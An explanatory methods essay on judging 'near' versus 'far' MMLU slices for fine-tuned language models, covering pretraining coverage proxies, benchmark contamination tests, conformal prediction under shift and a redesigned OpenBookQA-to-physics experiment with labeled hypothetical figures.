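Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the benchmark's own words, which measures how varied its vocabulary is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch with the corpus. When the benchmark stays the same and only the corpus changes, the entropy is constant, so any difference in cross-entropy comes from the mismatch. Two MMLU subjects, however, can have different cross-entropies just because one has a more varied vocabulary. For the same reason, the lower cross-entropies for MMLU than for OpenBookQA in the table do not show that MMLU is closer to all three corpora.

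The other proxies for pretraining coverage have the same problem when used to rank MMLU subjects. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports perplexities from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 6-gram counts from an open corpus for all 57 subjects. The last column shows how quickly the model's ability to separate true from false statements fell as the wording became less familiar. More negative numbers mean a faster fall.

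| MMLU subject | Perplexity | Log-average 6-gram count | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 6.1 | 8.8 | 50% | −1.42 |
| College physics | 6.6 | 7.6 | 43% | −1.25 |
| High school world history | 8.5 | 7.1 | 86% | −2.04 |
| College chemistry | 8.6 | 7.5 | 47% | −0.52 |
| International law | 12.0 | 6.0 | 81% | −0.59 |
| Virology | 15.2 | 6.2 | 51% | −0.05 |
| Sociology | 16.0 | 6.5 | 86% | −0.57 |
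| Philosophy | 18.8 | 4.2 | 72% | −0.49 |
| Electrical engineering | 19.3 | 4.3 | 66% | −0.20 |
| Average of all 57 subjects | 12.1 | 6.7 | 68% | −0.79 |

College chemistry and college physics, which Wang and colleagues chose as the far set for BLoB, look better covered than the average subject on both measures. The far set in the original Laplace-LoRA experiment included professional law and electrical engineering, which are near opposite ends of the table. If these proxies are right, the subjects in a set can all be far from OpenBookQA and still differ widely in how well the pretraining corpus covers them.

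The two proxies agree moderately well, with a correlation of about −0.59 between perplexity and the 6-gram count across the 57 subjects. But neither predicts accuracy in the expected direction. Subjects with higher perplexity tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.39. Physics questions illustrate why, since their standard phrases and notation make each token easy to predict, but the answer may require several steps of calculation. Low perplexity on physics questions therefore doesn't establish that the model has read enough physics to answer them.

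### Familiar wording and robust knowledge

Haller and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's knowledge survives changes in wording. They joined each question to one of its answers to make a true or false statement. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vector for the last token and predicts whether the statement is true. AUROC here measures how well the probe separates true statements from false ones.

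They altered the statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order, negating them, and translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on each altered version. A low AUROC therefore means that the model's vectors no longer separate true statements from false ones well, not just that an old probe failed to transfer. The slopes in the table come from a regression of AUROC on average perplexity across the versions.

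OLMo 7B, whose training corpus is public, was used to check whether perplexity was a reasonable proxy. Across 12 versions of a set of simple true and false statements, perplexity and the log-average 6-gram count in that corpus correlated at −0.69. This supports using perplexity to compare different wordings, but it is weaker support for comparing subjects, because every version contained the same facts.

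For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all three of their methods for separating true from false got worse as perplexity rose. On MMLU, the decline was about as steep for the questions the model had answered correctly as for the full set, so a correct answer did not indicate robust knowledge. For Google's Gemma 3 models, however, the slopes on MMLU were slightly positive, with standard errors at least as large as the slopes.

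Translation made true and false statements harder to separate but did not measurably raise perplexity, which shows a weakness in the proxy. A model trained on a lot of French can predict French sentences well even if it learned a particular fact only from English text. Perplexity measures how familiar the wording is, so it did not reflect a change that affected the model's use of the fact.

Better-covered MMLU subjects appeared, if anything, less robust, since subjects with higher perplexity tended to have flatter slopes (a correlation of about 0.56). Question length explains part of this. Professional law, professional medicine and the three high school history subjects have by far the longest statements and the five steepest slopes. Long passages give a model more context for predicting the next token, which tends to lower perplexity. Without these five subjects, the correlation falls to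 about 0.44.

A subject's slope also depends on its starting AUROC. The probe's AUROC for virology was only 0.59 on the original statements, so it had little room to fall, and its slope of −0.05 is not evidence of robust knowledge. Haller and colleagues left their smallest Llama model out of a comparison of model sizes for the same reason. The safest reading is that they found no sign that coverage protects a subject against rewording, but their data don't show that coverage makes knowledge more fragile.

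Chung and Kim compared scores on the same questions across different corpora and appear to find that coverage helps. Haller and colleagues measured how much a fixed model's performance fell when the wording changed, and appear to find that coverage doesn't help. Both results could hold if, for example, a model's score fell from 85% to 70% after rewording on a well-covered subject, and from 60% to 55% on a poorly covered one. The well-covered subject would have the higher score before and after rewording, but also the larger loss.

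Both results also fit the idea that models do better on text that resembles their training data. So good coverage may explain a high score on the published questions in a far MMLU slice, but it does not guarantee a similar score when those questions are reworded.

### How contamination differs from coverage

Coverage means that the training data contained text on the same subject as the test, such as contract law textbooks. Contamination means that it contained the test questions themselves, or close copies. A model can learn contract law from textbooks and apply it to a question it has never seen, but it can also memorize the answer to a published question while knowing very little law.

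The two are hard to tell apart from a model's probabilities, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) found in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with documents of their own. These came from 7,814 pairs of documents matched for length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. The official model, trained without the replacements, was the control.

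For arXiv papers that were new to the model and appeared once, inclusion in training raised the average log-probability by 0.0232 per token relative to matched papers left out. Training on other, similar papers had a larger effect, raising the log-probability of the left-out papers by 0.0421 per token over the control. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, which favored this effect. Wikipedia pages left out of training gained only 0.0107 per token.

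A model that assigns high probability to MMLU law questions may have been trained on those questions or just on a lot of similar legal text. N-gram counts can miss contamination, because one leaked copy of a question adds only one to the count of each of its n-grams. A contaminated subject can therefore still look poorly covered.

### Tests for contamination

The most direct test is to search the corpus for the questions. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for matches of at least 40 words to make sure that their documents were new. Many MMLU questions are shorter than that, so a search for them must accept shorter matches, which are more likely to be coincidences or quotations from a common source. Either search can miss paraphrased copies. Outsiders can't search the corpus for Llama-2-7B.

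Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test that needs only the model's probabilities. It relies on the fact that the order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary. A model that never saw the file should have no preference for the published order, while a model that memorized the file may give that order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues split the file into shards, which are groups of neighboring questions, and calculate for each shard i:

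s_i = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled order)

A t-test then checks whether the average of s_i is above zero. Suppose a shard has a log-probability of −900 in the published order and averages −904 over many shuffles, so s_i is 4. A difference like this in one shard could be chance, but consistently positive differences across 50 shards would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the file.

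To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text into which they had inserted benchmark files. The test missed all three files that appeared once in the main experiment, including one made from OpenBookQA. It detected some files that appeared twice, was fairly reliable at around four copies, and easily detected files that appeared ten or more times.

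Oren and colleagues also applied the test to Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B, the base models in several of the fine-tuning experiments. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model had never seen the file.

| Test set | p-value, Llama-2-7B | p-value, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.513 | 0.638 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.318 | 0.001 |
| MMLU, 43 subjects combined | 0.014 | 0.011 |

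Llama-2-7B shows some evidence of contamination on MMLU, which researchers use as the far set, and none on the fine-tuning or near sets. The MMLU result isn't proof, because the questions in some of its files may not be in arbitrary order. Oren and colleagues dropped 14 of the 57 subjects because the test flagged them for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for a model trained only on biomedical papers. They describe the remaining evidence as heuristic. The p-values combine all the remaining subjects, so they can't be used to identify which ones leaked. The test also can't detect training on the original exams from which students copied MMLU's questions, because the questions were in a different order there.

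Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a single text was in the training data. The simplest methods flag texts to which the model gives a high probability. Others use only the probabilities of the least likely tokens, or compare the model with a second model that was not trained on the text. In *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2025) examined why published results for these methods disagree so much. They ran up to 5,760 experiments per method on two families of open models, varying the subject area, text length and model size.

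Most AUROCs fell between 0.50 and 0.52, barely above chance. A few were much higher, including one of 0.92, so a test of only one setting could easily have looked like a success. The best cut-off between seen and unseen texts also changed with the subject area and the model, so a cut-off chosen on Wikipedia pages or law questions might not work for physics questions.

The seen and unseen texts in such tests often differ in date or topic. Banaei and colleagues avoided this flaw by using matched pairs. The best method that used only the target model had an AUROC of 0.566. Comparing the model with the control, an ideal reference that no outsider would have, raised AUROC to 0.767. But at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, this method detected only 3.8% of the documents that had appeared once. If 50 of 1,000 questions had leaked, a test with those error rates would correctly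 flag about 2 questions and wrongly flag 9 or 10.

Documents with more copies in the training data were easier to detect. With the ideal reference, the share of arXiv papers detected rose from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight. Groups of documents were also much easier to detect than single ones. A comparison of 13 matched pairs had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the included documents. An MMLU subject has at least 100 questions, which may be enough for a group test, but the test would also require unseen questions of the same kind and difficulty and a close copy of the model trained without the subject. Nobody outside Meta can make such a copy of Llama-2-7B.

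### MMLU-CF and other reworded questions

Another approach is to test whether scores fall on new questions. For *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built an MMLU-style benchmark with 10,000 secret test questions and 10,000 public ones. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the secret questions. This 14.6-point gap doesn't measure contamination alone, because MMLU-CF isn't a reworded copy of MMLU. Zhao and colleagues collected new questions from the web and chose harder ones, since they considered almost a third of MMLU too easy.

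They then changed the questions in three steps and measured GPT-4o's accuracy after each:

| Version of the new questions | GPT-4o accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU itself | 88.0% | – |
| New questions, original wording | 79.8% | 8.2 |
| After rephrasing | 78.6% | 1.2 |
| After also shuffling the options | 77.9% | 0.7 |
| After also replacing some options with "None of the other choices" | 73.4% | 4.5 |

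More than half of the gap existed before any rewriting, so it may come from difficulty, contamination of MMLU or both. The last step makes questions harder even for someone who has never seen them. Only rephrasing and shuffling leave the difficulty roughly unchanged, and together they lower GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points. That drop is a rough estimate of how much GPT-4o relied on the exact form of the new questions, which also came from public web pages. It doesn't measure how much GPT-4o had memorized from MMLU.

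Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence of leakage. When they gave some models only the question from an MMLU item, the models produced answer options identical to the originals. This is hard to explain unless the item was in the training data, at least when the options are distinctive, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how many questions leaked or from which subjects.

### What is known subject by subject

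Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, estimated contamination separately for each MMLU subject. They took nine questions per subject, searched the web for the start of each, and looked at the top five results. A question counted as contaminated if the results contained more than 30% of its 8-grams as well as the correct answer. The contamination rate was 13.8% overall, but 66.7% in philosophy, 55.6% in anatomy, 44.4% in electrical engineering and 33.3% in college physics.

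These percentages are much less precise than they look. The figure for philosophy is six questions out of nine, which is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 93%. For college physics, three out of nine, the range is about 7% to 70%. Finding a question online now also doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it, and some of the pages may be newer than Llama-2-7B.

Reddy M and Karmakar assume the size of contamination's effect on scores. They multiply accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4, which gives a gain of about four points for MMLU as a whole. They did not compare accuracy on contaminated and clean questions.

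One study tested six models on reworded questions, about 17 in each of six subjects. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when GPT-4o rewrote the questions to describe key terms indirectly. The drop was 19.8 points on professional law and 2.1 points on high school US history. The study presents the large drop on law as a sign of contamination, but the contamination rate it cites in support is for professional accounting. The rewording may also have made long legal questions harder or changed their meaning.

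In a third test, the models had to restore one hidden word of a question or one hidden wrong option. The test flagged 72.5% of the questions, but a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The models restored a hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases. That is better evidence of memorization, though some options, such as the next number in a series, are easy to guess.

Philosophy has the highest contamination rate in these web searches and electrical engineering the joint third-highest, yet both are among the least covered subjects by perplexity and n-gram count. Both results could be true, since a subject can have few related texts but many copies of its exam questions. The mismatch could also be due to the small sample. For now, nobody can say with confidence which MMLU subjects were contaminated for Llama-2-7B, or by how much.

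### How uneven contamination could reverse a comparison

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares fine-tuning with and without leaked benchmark questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 42.5% on six reasoning benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. After fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the six test sets, it averaged 53.3%, which is 10.8 points higher. The gain was 18.3 points on one mathematics contest and zero on another. These figures are at best a rough guide to the effect of leaks in pretraining, because the same number of copies probably has a smaller effect in a huge pretraining corpus than in a small fine-tuning set.

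Suppose a model would score 60% on a near slice and 54% on a far one if it had seen neither, but 10% of the near questions and 70% of the far ones leaked, raising accuracy on those questions by 20 points. Suppose also that the model's average confidence is 75% on both slices.

| | Near slice | Far slice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without leaks | 60% | 54% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy without leaks | 15 points | 21 points |
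| Share of questions leaked | 10% | 70% |
| Gain from leaks | 0.10 × 20 = 2 points | 0.70 × 20 = 14 points |
| Measured accuracy | 62% | 68% |
| Measured gap between confidence and accuracy | 13 points | 7 points |

The model now appears more accurate and better calibrated on far material than on near material, although the opposite is true for questions it hasn't seen. If having seen a question raised accuracy on it by 10.8 points instead of 20, the measured accuracies would be 61.1% and 61.6%, and the six-point difference would shrink to half a point.

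Scores from before fine-tuning don't fully solve the problem. If the base model had memorized the leaked answers and fine-tuning made it forget them, its far score would fall from 68% to 54%. A researcher could mistake this drop for a 14-point loss of knowledge about the subject, when the model had forgotten only the leaked answers.

Contamination can't have inflated every published far result by this much. Llama-2-7B scored close to chance on college physics, so any leaked questions helped it very little. Qwen2.5-7B did much better on the same subject, so memorized answers could account for more of its score.

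## Test designs that support a claim about near and far

Leaked questions can make a far slice look easier than a near one, and differences in difficulty or answer format can also distort the comparison. No single test design removes all these problems, so researchers need one that controls for the ones that would undermine their claim.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
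| Train on some MMLU subjects, test on others | Answer format and the benchmark | Difficulty, pretraining coverage, contamination |
| Swap source and target | The pair of datasets; the difficulty gap cancels in the average | Pretraining coverage; needs training data for both |
| Graded shifts | Everything except the graded feature, if the grading works | Whether real shifts resemble the graded one |
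| Model with an open pretraining corpus | The pretraining text, which anyone can search | Paraphrased copies; whether closed models behave alike |
| Questions written after the training cut-off | No exact copies in the training data | Difficulty; how well pretraining covered the subject |

### Held-out subjects and swapped pairs

If researchers fine-tune on some MMLU subjects and test on the rest, a new answer format can't explain a lower score on the held-out subjects. They have to train on some of MMLU's test questions, but there are enough for both training and testing. The held-out subjects may still be harder or have longer questions.

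Jo used this design with opinion polls. He sorted poll questions into eight topics, fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B on one topic at a time and tested it on the others, so each pair of topics was tested in both directions. He scored the model by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the model's answers into the public's. In all but one case, the fine-tuned model was closer to the public's answers than the base model was. Some of the largest improvements came from fine-tuning on COVID-19 or politics and testing on trust in institutions. Jo concludes that the topics are probably related.

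Part of the improvement may have little to do with topic. In another test, Jo rescaled all the base model's logits by a single number, which cut the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Fine-tuning reached 0.13 on new questions. Changing only how spread out the model's answers were therefore achieved about half of the gain, and a model could learn that change from polls on any topic. The differences between pairs of topics are better evidence that some topics are related.

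Swapping source and target requires training data for both. Groups of MMLU subjects can provide this, but a single subject with about 100 questions is too small.

### Graded shifts

A test needs more than two levels to show how performance changes between near and far. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses four, defined by what the training data contained. Its tasks transform strings of letters. One rule turns APPL into NCCY by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another turns NCCY into CCYN by moving the first letter to the end. At the lowest level, the test uses the same transformations as training. The second level, called "compositional", recombines familiar transformations. The third mixes familiar and new ones, and the fourth uses only new ones.

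A researcher can also change one feature by a chosen amount. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) shifts the distribution of selected features and keeps the conditional distribution of the others fixed. For exam questions, a researcher could raise the share of long questions while keeping the same mix of subjects at each length.

Mixing more physics questions into an OpenBookQA test adds no new information about accuracy. If a model scores 80% on OpenBookQA and 50% on physics, it will score 65% on an even mix of the two, whatever caused the gap. A useful scale from near to far has to change the questions themselves, for instance by adding reasoning steps.

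Graded shifts can also be artificial. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts between real data sources, cautions that synthetic changes to realistic data may not resemble shifts in practice.

Testing on harder versions of the training task is a common compromise. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small models to imitate larger ones on tasks that included Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Small models that learned from their own attempts did better on harder puzzles than those that learned from the larger model's answers, though the advantage didn't reliably last after further training. Both groups faced the same puzzles, so difficulty can't explain the difference between them, but it could still explain why scores fall as the puzzles get harder.

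### Open corpora and new questions

With an open model such as OLMo, researchers can search the pretraining text for each test question and for related material. They could fine-tune OLMo on OpenBookQA and compare well-covered law questions with poorly covered ones of similar difficulty. Both groups would be far from the fine-tuning set, so a difference between them would be evidence about pretraining. But existing proxies for coverage rank subjects poorly, and results for OLMo may not apply to Llama.

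Questions written after the training cut-off address contamination more directly, provided the writers didn't copy old ones. They don't make the subject new, since a question about electric circuits written in 2026 still tests physics that textbooks have covered for more than a century. New questions may also be harder than the old ones, and giving both sets to the same students would help check this.

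New test sets also become less useful with repeated use. The forum post *the true test dataset for a generalised task* warns that repeatedly tuning against a shifted test set turns it into another validation set, and suggests keeping several sets in reserve. At least five papers have reported results on OpenBookQA, ARC and MMLU, so newer methods may suit those datasets in particular.

### How BOSS selects its datasets

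Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, objected that researchers often chose shifted datasets because they were popular. Their benchmark, BOSS, has one source and three shifted targets for each of five language tasks. They used three criteria:

1. The source should be large and diverse.
2. The targets should come from different kinds of text and have low semantic similarity to the source.
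3. The shift should be challenging, with priority for datasets that cause the largest drop in performance.

A performance drop is thus an explicit criterion. Yuan and colleagues measured the similarity of two datasets by averaging each one's embeddings and taking the cosine similarity between the averages. For sentiment analysis, they chose Amazon product reviews as the source and fine-tuned T5-large, an older language model, on them. The model scored 90.9 on the Amazon test set. The table shows the six candidate targets.

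| Candidate | Similarity to Amazon | T5-large score | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC (product reviews) | 86.0 | 95.6 | No |
| DynaSent (adversarial sentences) | 57.3 | 47.4 | Yes |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 49.2 | 89.3 | No |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 36.7 | 92.7 | No |
| SST (film reviews) | 33.7 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9 | Yes |

Yuan and colleagues describe DynaSent as having low similarity to Amazon, but it is the second most similar of the six datasets. It also has the lowest score. People wrote some of its sentences to mislead a model, so its low score is more likely due to difficulty than to distance. The high scores on DSC and IMDb may partly reflect an easier task, since these datasets have two classes instead of three.

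BOSS is useful for comparing training methods on hard material. It can't show how much performance usually falls under a shift, because its datasets were chosen partly for their large drops. This choice may also affect one of its main findings, that large models given worked examples handle shifted data better than smaller fine-tuned models do. The datasets were selected partly because a fine-tuned T5-large did badly on them, so the comparison may be biased against similar models. Selecting datasets by similarity alone would avoid this.

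### Moving calibration data between subjects

A shift can also separate the data used to set a confidence threshold from the data used to test it. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The researcher takes calibration questions with known answers and gives each a score:

S = 1 − p(correct option)

The threshold q is roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. For a new question, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. The 90% guarantee holds if the calibration and test questions come from the same distribution.

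Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapted this method for shifted questions. (They are not the team behind Bayesian-LoRA.) They turn the questions from both subjects into embeddings and train a classifier to estimate the probability p̂ that a question belongs to the target subject. Each calibration question then receives a weight:

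w = p̂ / (1 − p̂) × (number of calibration questions / number of target questions)

Calibration questions that resemble the target subject count for more. The new threshold is the smallest q for which

(sum of w over questions with S ≤ q) / (sum of all w + λ) ≥ 0.90

where λ is a reserve for the new question's unknown score. By default, it equals the largest weight. Every question in the target subject gets the same threshold, so the weights measure closeness to the subject as a whole.

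Suppose the target rate is 60% and four calibration questions have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Standard conformal prediction gives the four scores and the reserve a share of one fifth each, so the first three scores reach 60% and q is 0.5. If the first two questions have weights of 0.5 and the last two have weights of 2, then λ is 2 and the total, including λ, is 7. The first three questions now account for 3/7 of the total, or 43%, so q rises to 0.8. A new question whose top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25 would get a set of one answer under the standard method and two under the weighted method.

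Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on 10,000 MMLU questions with six answer options each. They divided the questions into 17 "subjects", probably groups of MMLU's 57. Calibrating on one subject and testing on another gave 272 ordered pairs. With the standard method, every model fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several had a median below 90%. Weighting raised the median for every model and made the answer sets only modestly larger.

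The experiment is good evidence that a guarantee calibrated on one subject may fail on another, but it doesn't show that distance between the subjects causes the failure. An easy calibration subject produces low scores and a low threshold, which will be too strict for a harder subject no matter how similar the two are. Lin and colleagues also did no fine-tuning, so their results aren't evidence about distance from a fine-tuning set.

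The method may not become more cautious when all the calibration weights are low, although Lin and colleagues write that it does. If every weight is 0.01, the default λ is also 0.01, and the shares are the same as if every weight were 1. The method then gives the standard threshold, even if the target is very far from all the calibration questions. It changes the threshold only when some calibration questions look more like the target than others.

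### Looser uses of the label

Piskorz and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for seven benchmarks that measure forgetting. They compared the average score before and after training on medical, scientific or arithmetic tasks. At the lower of two learning rates, which set the size of each training update, the average changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The benchmarks were the same at both rates, so the size of the drop can't measure how far they are from the training data.

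Jo uses MMLU as an "out-of-task" check on his models tuned on polls and on the game show Family Feud. The Family Feud model scored higher on MMLU after tuning, but it also cut off about a third of its short stories and usually left out the punchlines of its jokes, problems that MMLU could not detect.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses "OOD" to mean "out of domain". The researchers instructed models to act as one of 21 assistants, each with a limited purpose, and then asked 3,351 factual MMLU questions that the assistants should refuse. A correct answer counts as a failure because the assistant's instructions, rather than any training data, determine what is out of domain. Llama-3.1 8B refused 25% of the questions, while Qwen-3 235B refused 99%. Gemma-3 27B refused 94% in English but only 50% in Chinese.

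| Study | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Piskorz and colleagues | Whether training lowered average performance on other tasks | Which benchmarks are near or far |
| Jo | Whether tuning on polls or a game show changed MMLU scores | Whether topic or answer format caused the change |
| Lei and colleagues | Whether an assistant refuses questions outside its purpose | Whether the questions are unfamiliar to the model |

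### Stating the scope of a result

Farquhar and Gal meant their reporting template to help researchers describe the scope of a shift carefully. A statement of scope for an MMLU slice should name the reference distribution and the type of shift, explain how the researchers chose the slice, and give the distance measure and controls. It should also name the training stage because "in-distribution" is ambiguous for models trained in several phases, as *AP-OOD* points out.

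Even a clear statement of scope can't establish that a result will hold elsewhere. *AP-OOD*, by Hofmann and colleagues, notes that it remains unclear how well results on specific datasets indicate a general ability to detect OOD inputs, because so many plausible inputs remain untested. Of the six detectors it compared that used the model's output on a translation task, entropy was the best on text from the Koran, with an AUROC of 86.0%, and the worst on medical text, at 50.5%. A researcher who tested on only one of these datasets could have concluded that entropy was the best of the six or the worst, depending on the dataset.

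Choosing slices at random helps support a claim about MMLU subjects in general. If a method beats its rival on at least nine of ten randomly chosen subjects, chance is an unlikely explanation, since an equally good method would do so only about 1% of the time. The result would not support a claim about other exams or everyday conversations.

### OpenBookQA to MMLU physics, redesigned

Suppose a team wants to know whether fine-tuning on OpenBookQA harms a model's accuracy in physics. The reference distribution is OpenBookQA's 4,957 training questions. The team chooses OLMo-2-7B, whose pretraining text is public. It first checks that the base model scores well above 25% on physics, because a model that didn't would have little knowledge to lose.

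A team can use MMLU's three physics subjects, conceptual, high school and college physics, as three levels instead of a single far label. The number of questions needed depends on how often one of the two models being compared is right and the other wrong. If that happens on a fifth of the questions, the team needs about 620 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. With only the 100 or so college physics questions, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. To reach 620, the team takes 100 questions from each subject and asks physics teachers to write another 320 across the same levels after OLMo's training cut-off. Experts check every answer.

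Before scoring any answers, the team measures each question's nearest-neighbour distance to the training questions, using embeddings from a separate sentence encoder. Fine-tuning doesn't affect this encoder, so the distances are the same for every checkpoint. The team compares the distances for physics with those for held-out OpenBookQA questions and ARC questions of similar length. If physics isn't farther from the training questions than ARC is, the team drops the "far" label. A greater distance shows only that the encoder represents the questions differently, as Li and colleagues argue about such features. The team also searches OLMo's corpus for the MMLU questions and for related physics text.

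The first control is the base model with five OpenBookQA examples in its prompt, to teach it the answer format. The second is a copy of the model fine-tuned on 4,957 MMLU questions from subjects other than physics, for the same number of steps. The team tests both fine-tuned models on both datasets, which adds a swapped comparison, and repeats each training run several times. Here are some made-up results:

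| Model | Physics, 620 questions | OpenBookQA, 500 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with five examples | 46% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on OpenBookQA | 43% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned on other MMLU subjects | 48% | 76% |

A typical shift table would show only the 39-point drop from 82% on OpenBookQA to 43% on physics. The base model already scored 24 points lower on physics than on OpenBookQA, so most of that drop existed before fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA scored five points lower on physics than the one fine-tuned on other MMLU subjects. If one of these models is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the 95% interval for this gap is about 1.5 to 8.5 points. The OpenBookQA model also scored three points lower on physics than the base model. Under the same assumption, the interval for that change runs from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 0.5. Variation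 between training runs would widen both intervals.

The team should also report the MMLU and newly written questions separately. If the five-point gap appears in both groups, leaked questions are unlikely to be the main cause. Each level has only about 200 questions, so any trend from conceptual to college physics would be a rough guide.

If the distance check supports the label, the team can conclude that fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B on OpenBookQA instead of on other MMLU subjects lowered its score by about five points on physics questions that are farther from OpenBookQA than ARC is. The results don't establish that fine-tuning damaged what the base model knew about physics, because the interval for that comparison includes zero. If the corpus search finds plenty of physics, the results also don't show how the model handles unfamiliar subjects. A claim about law would require testing on law questions.
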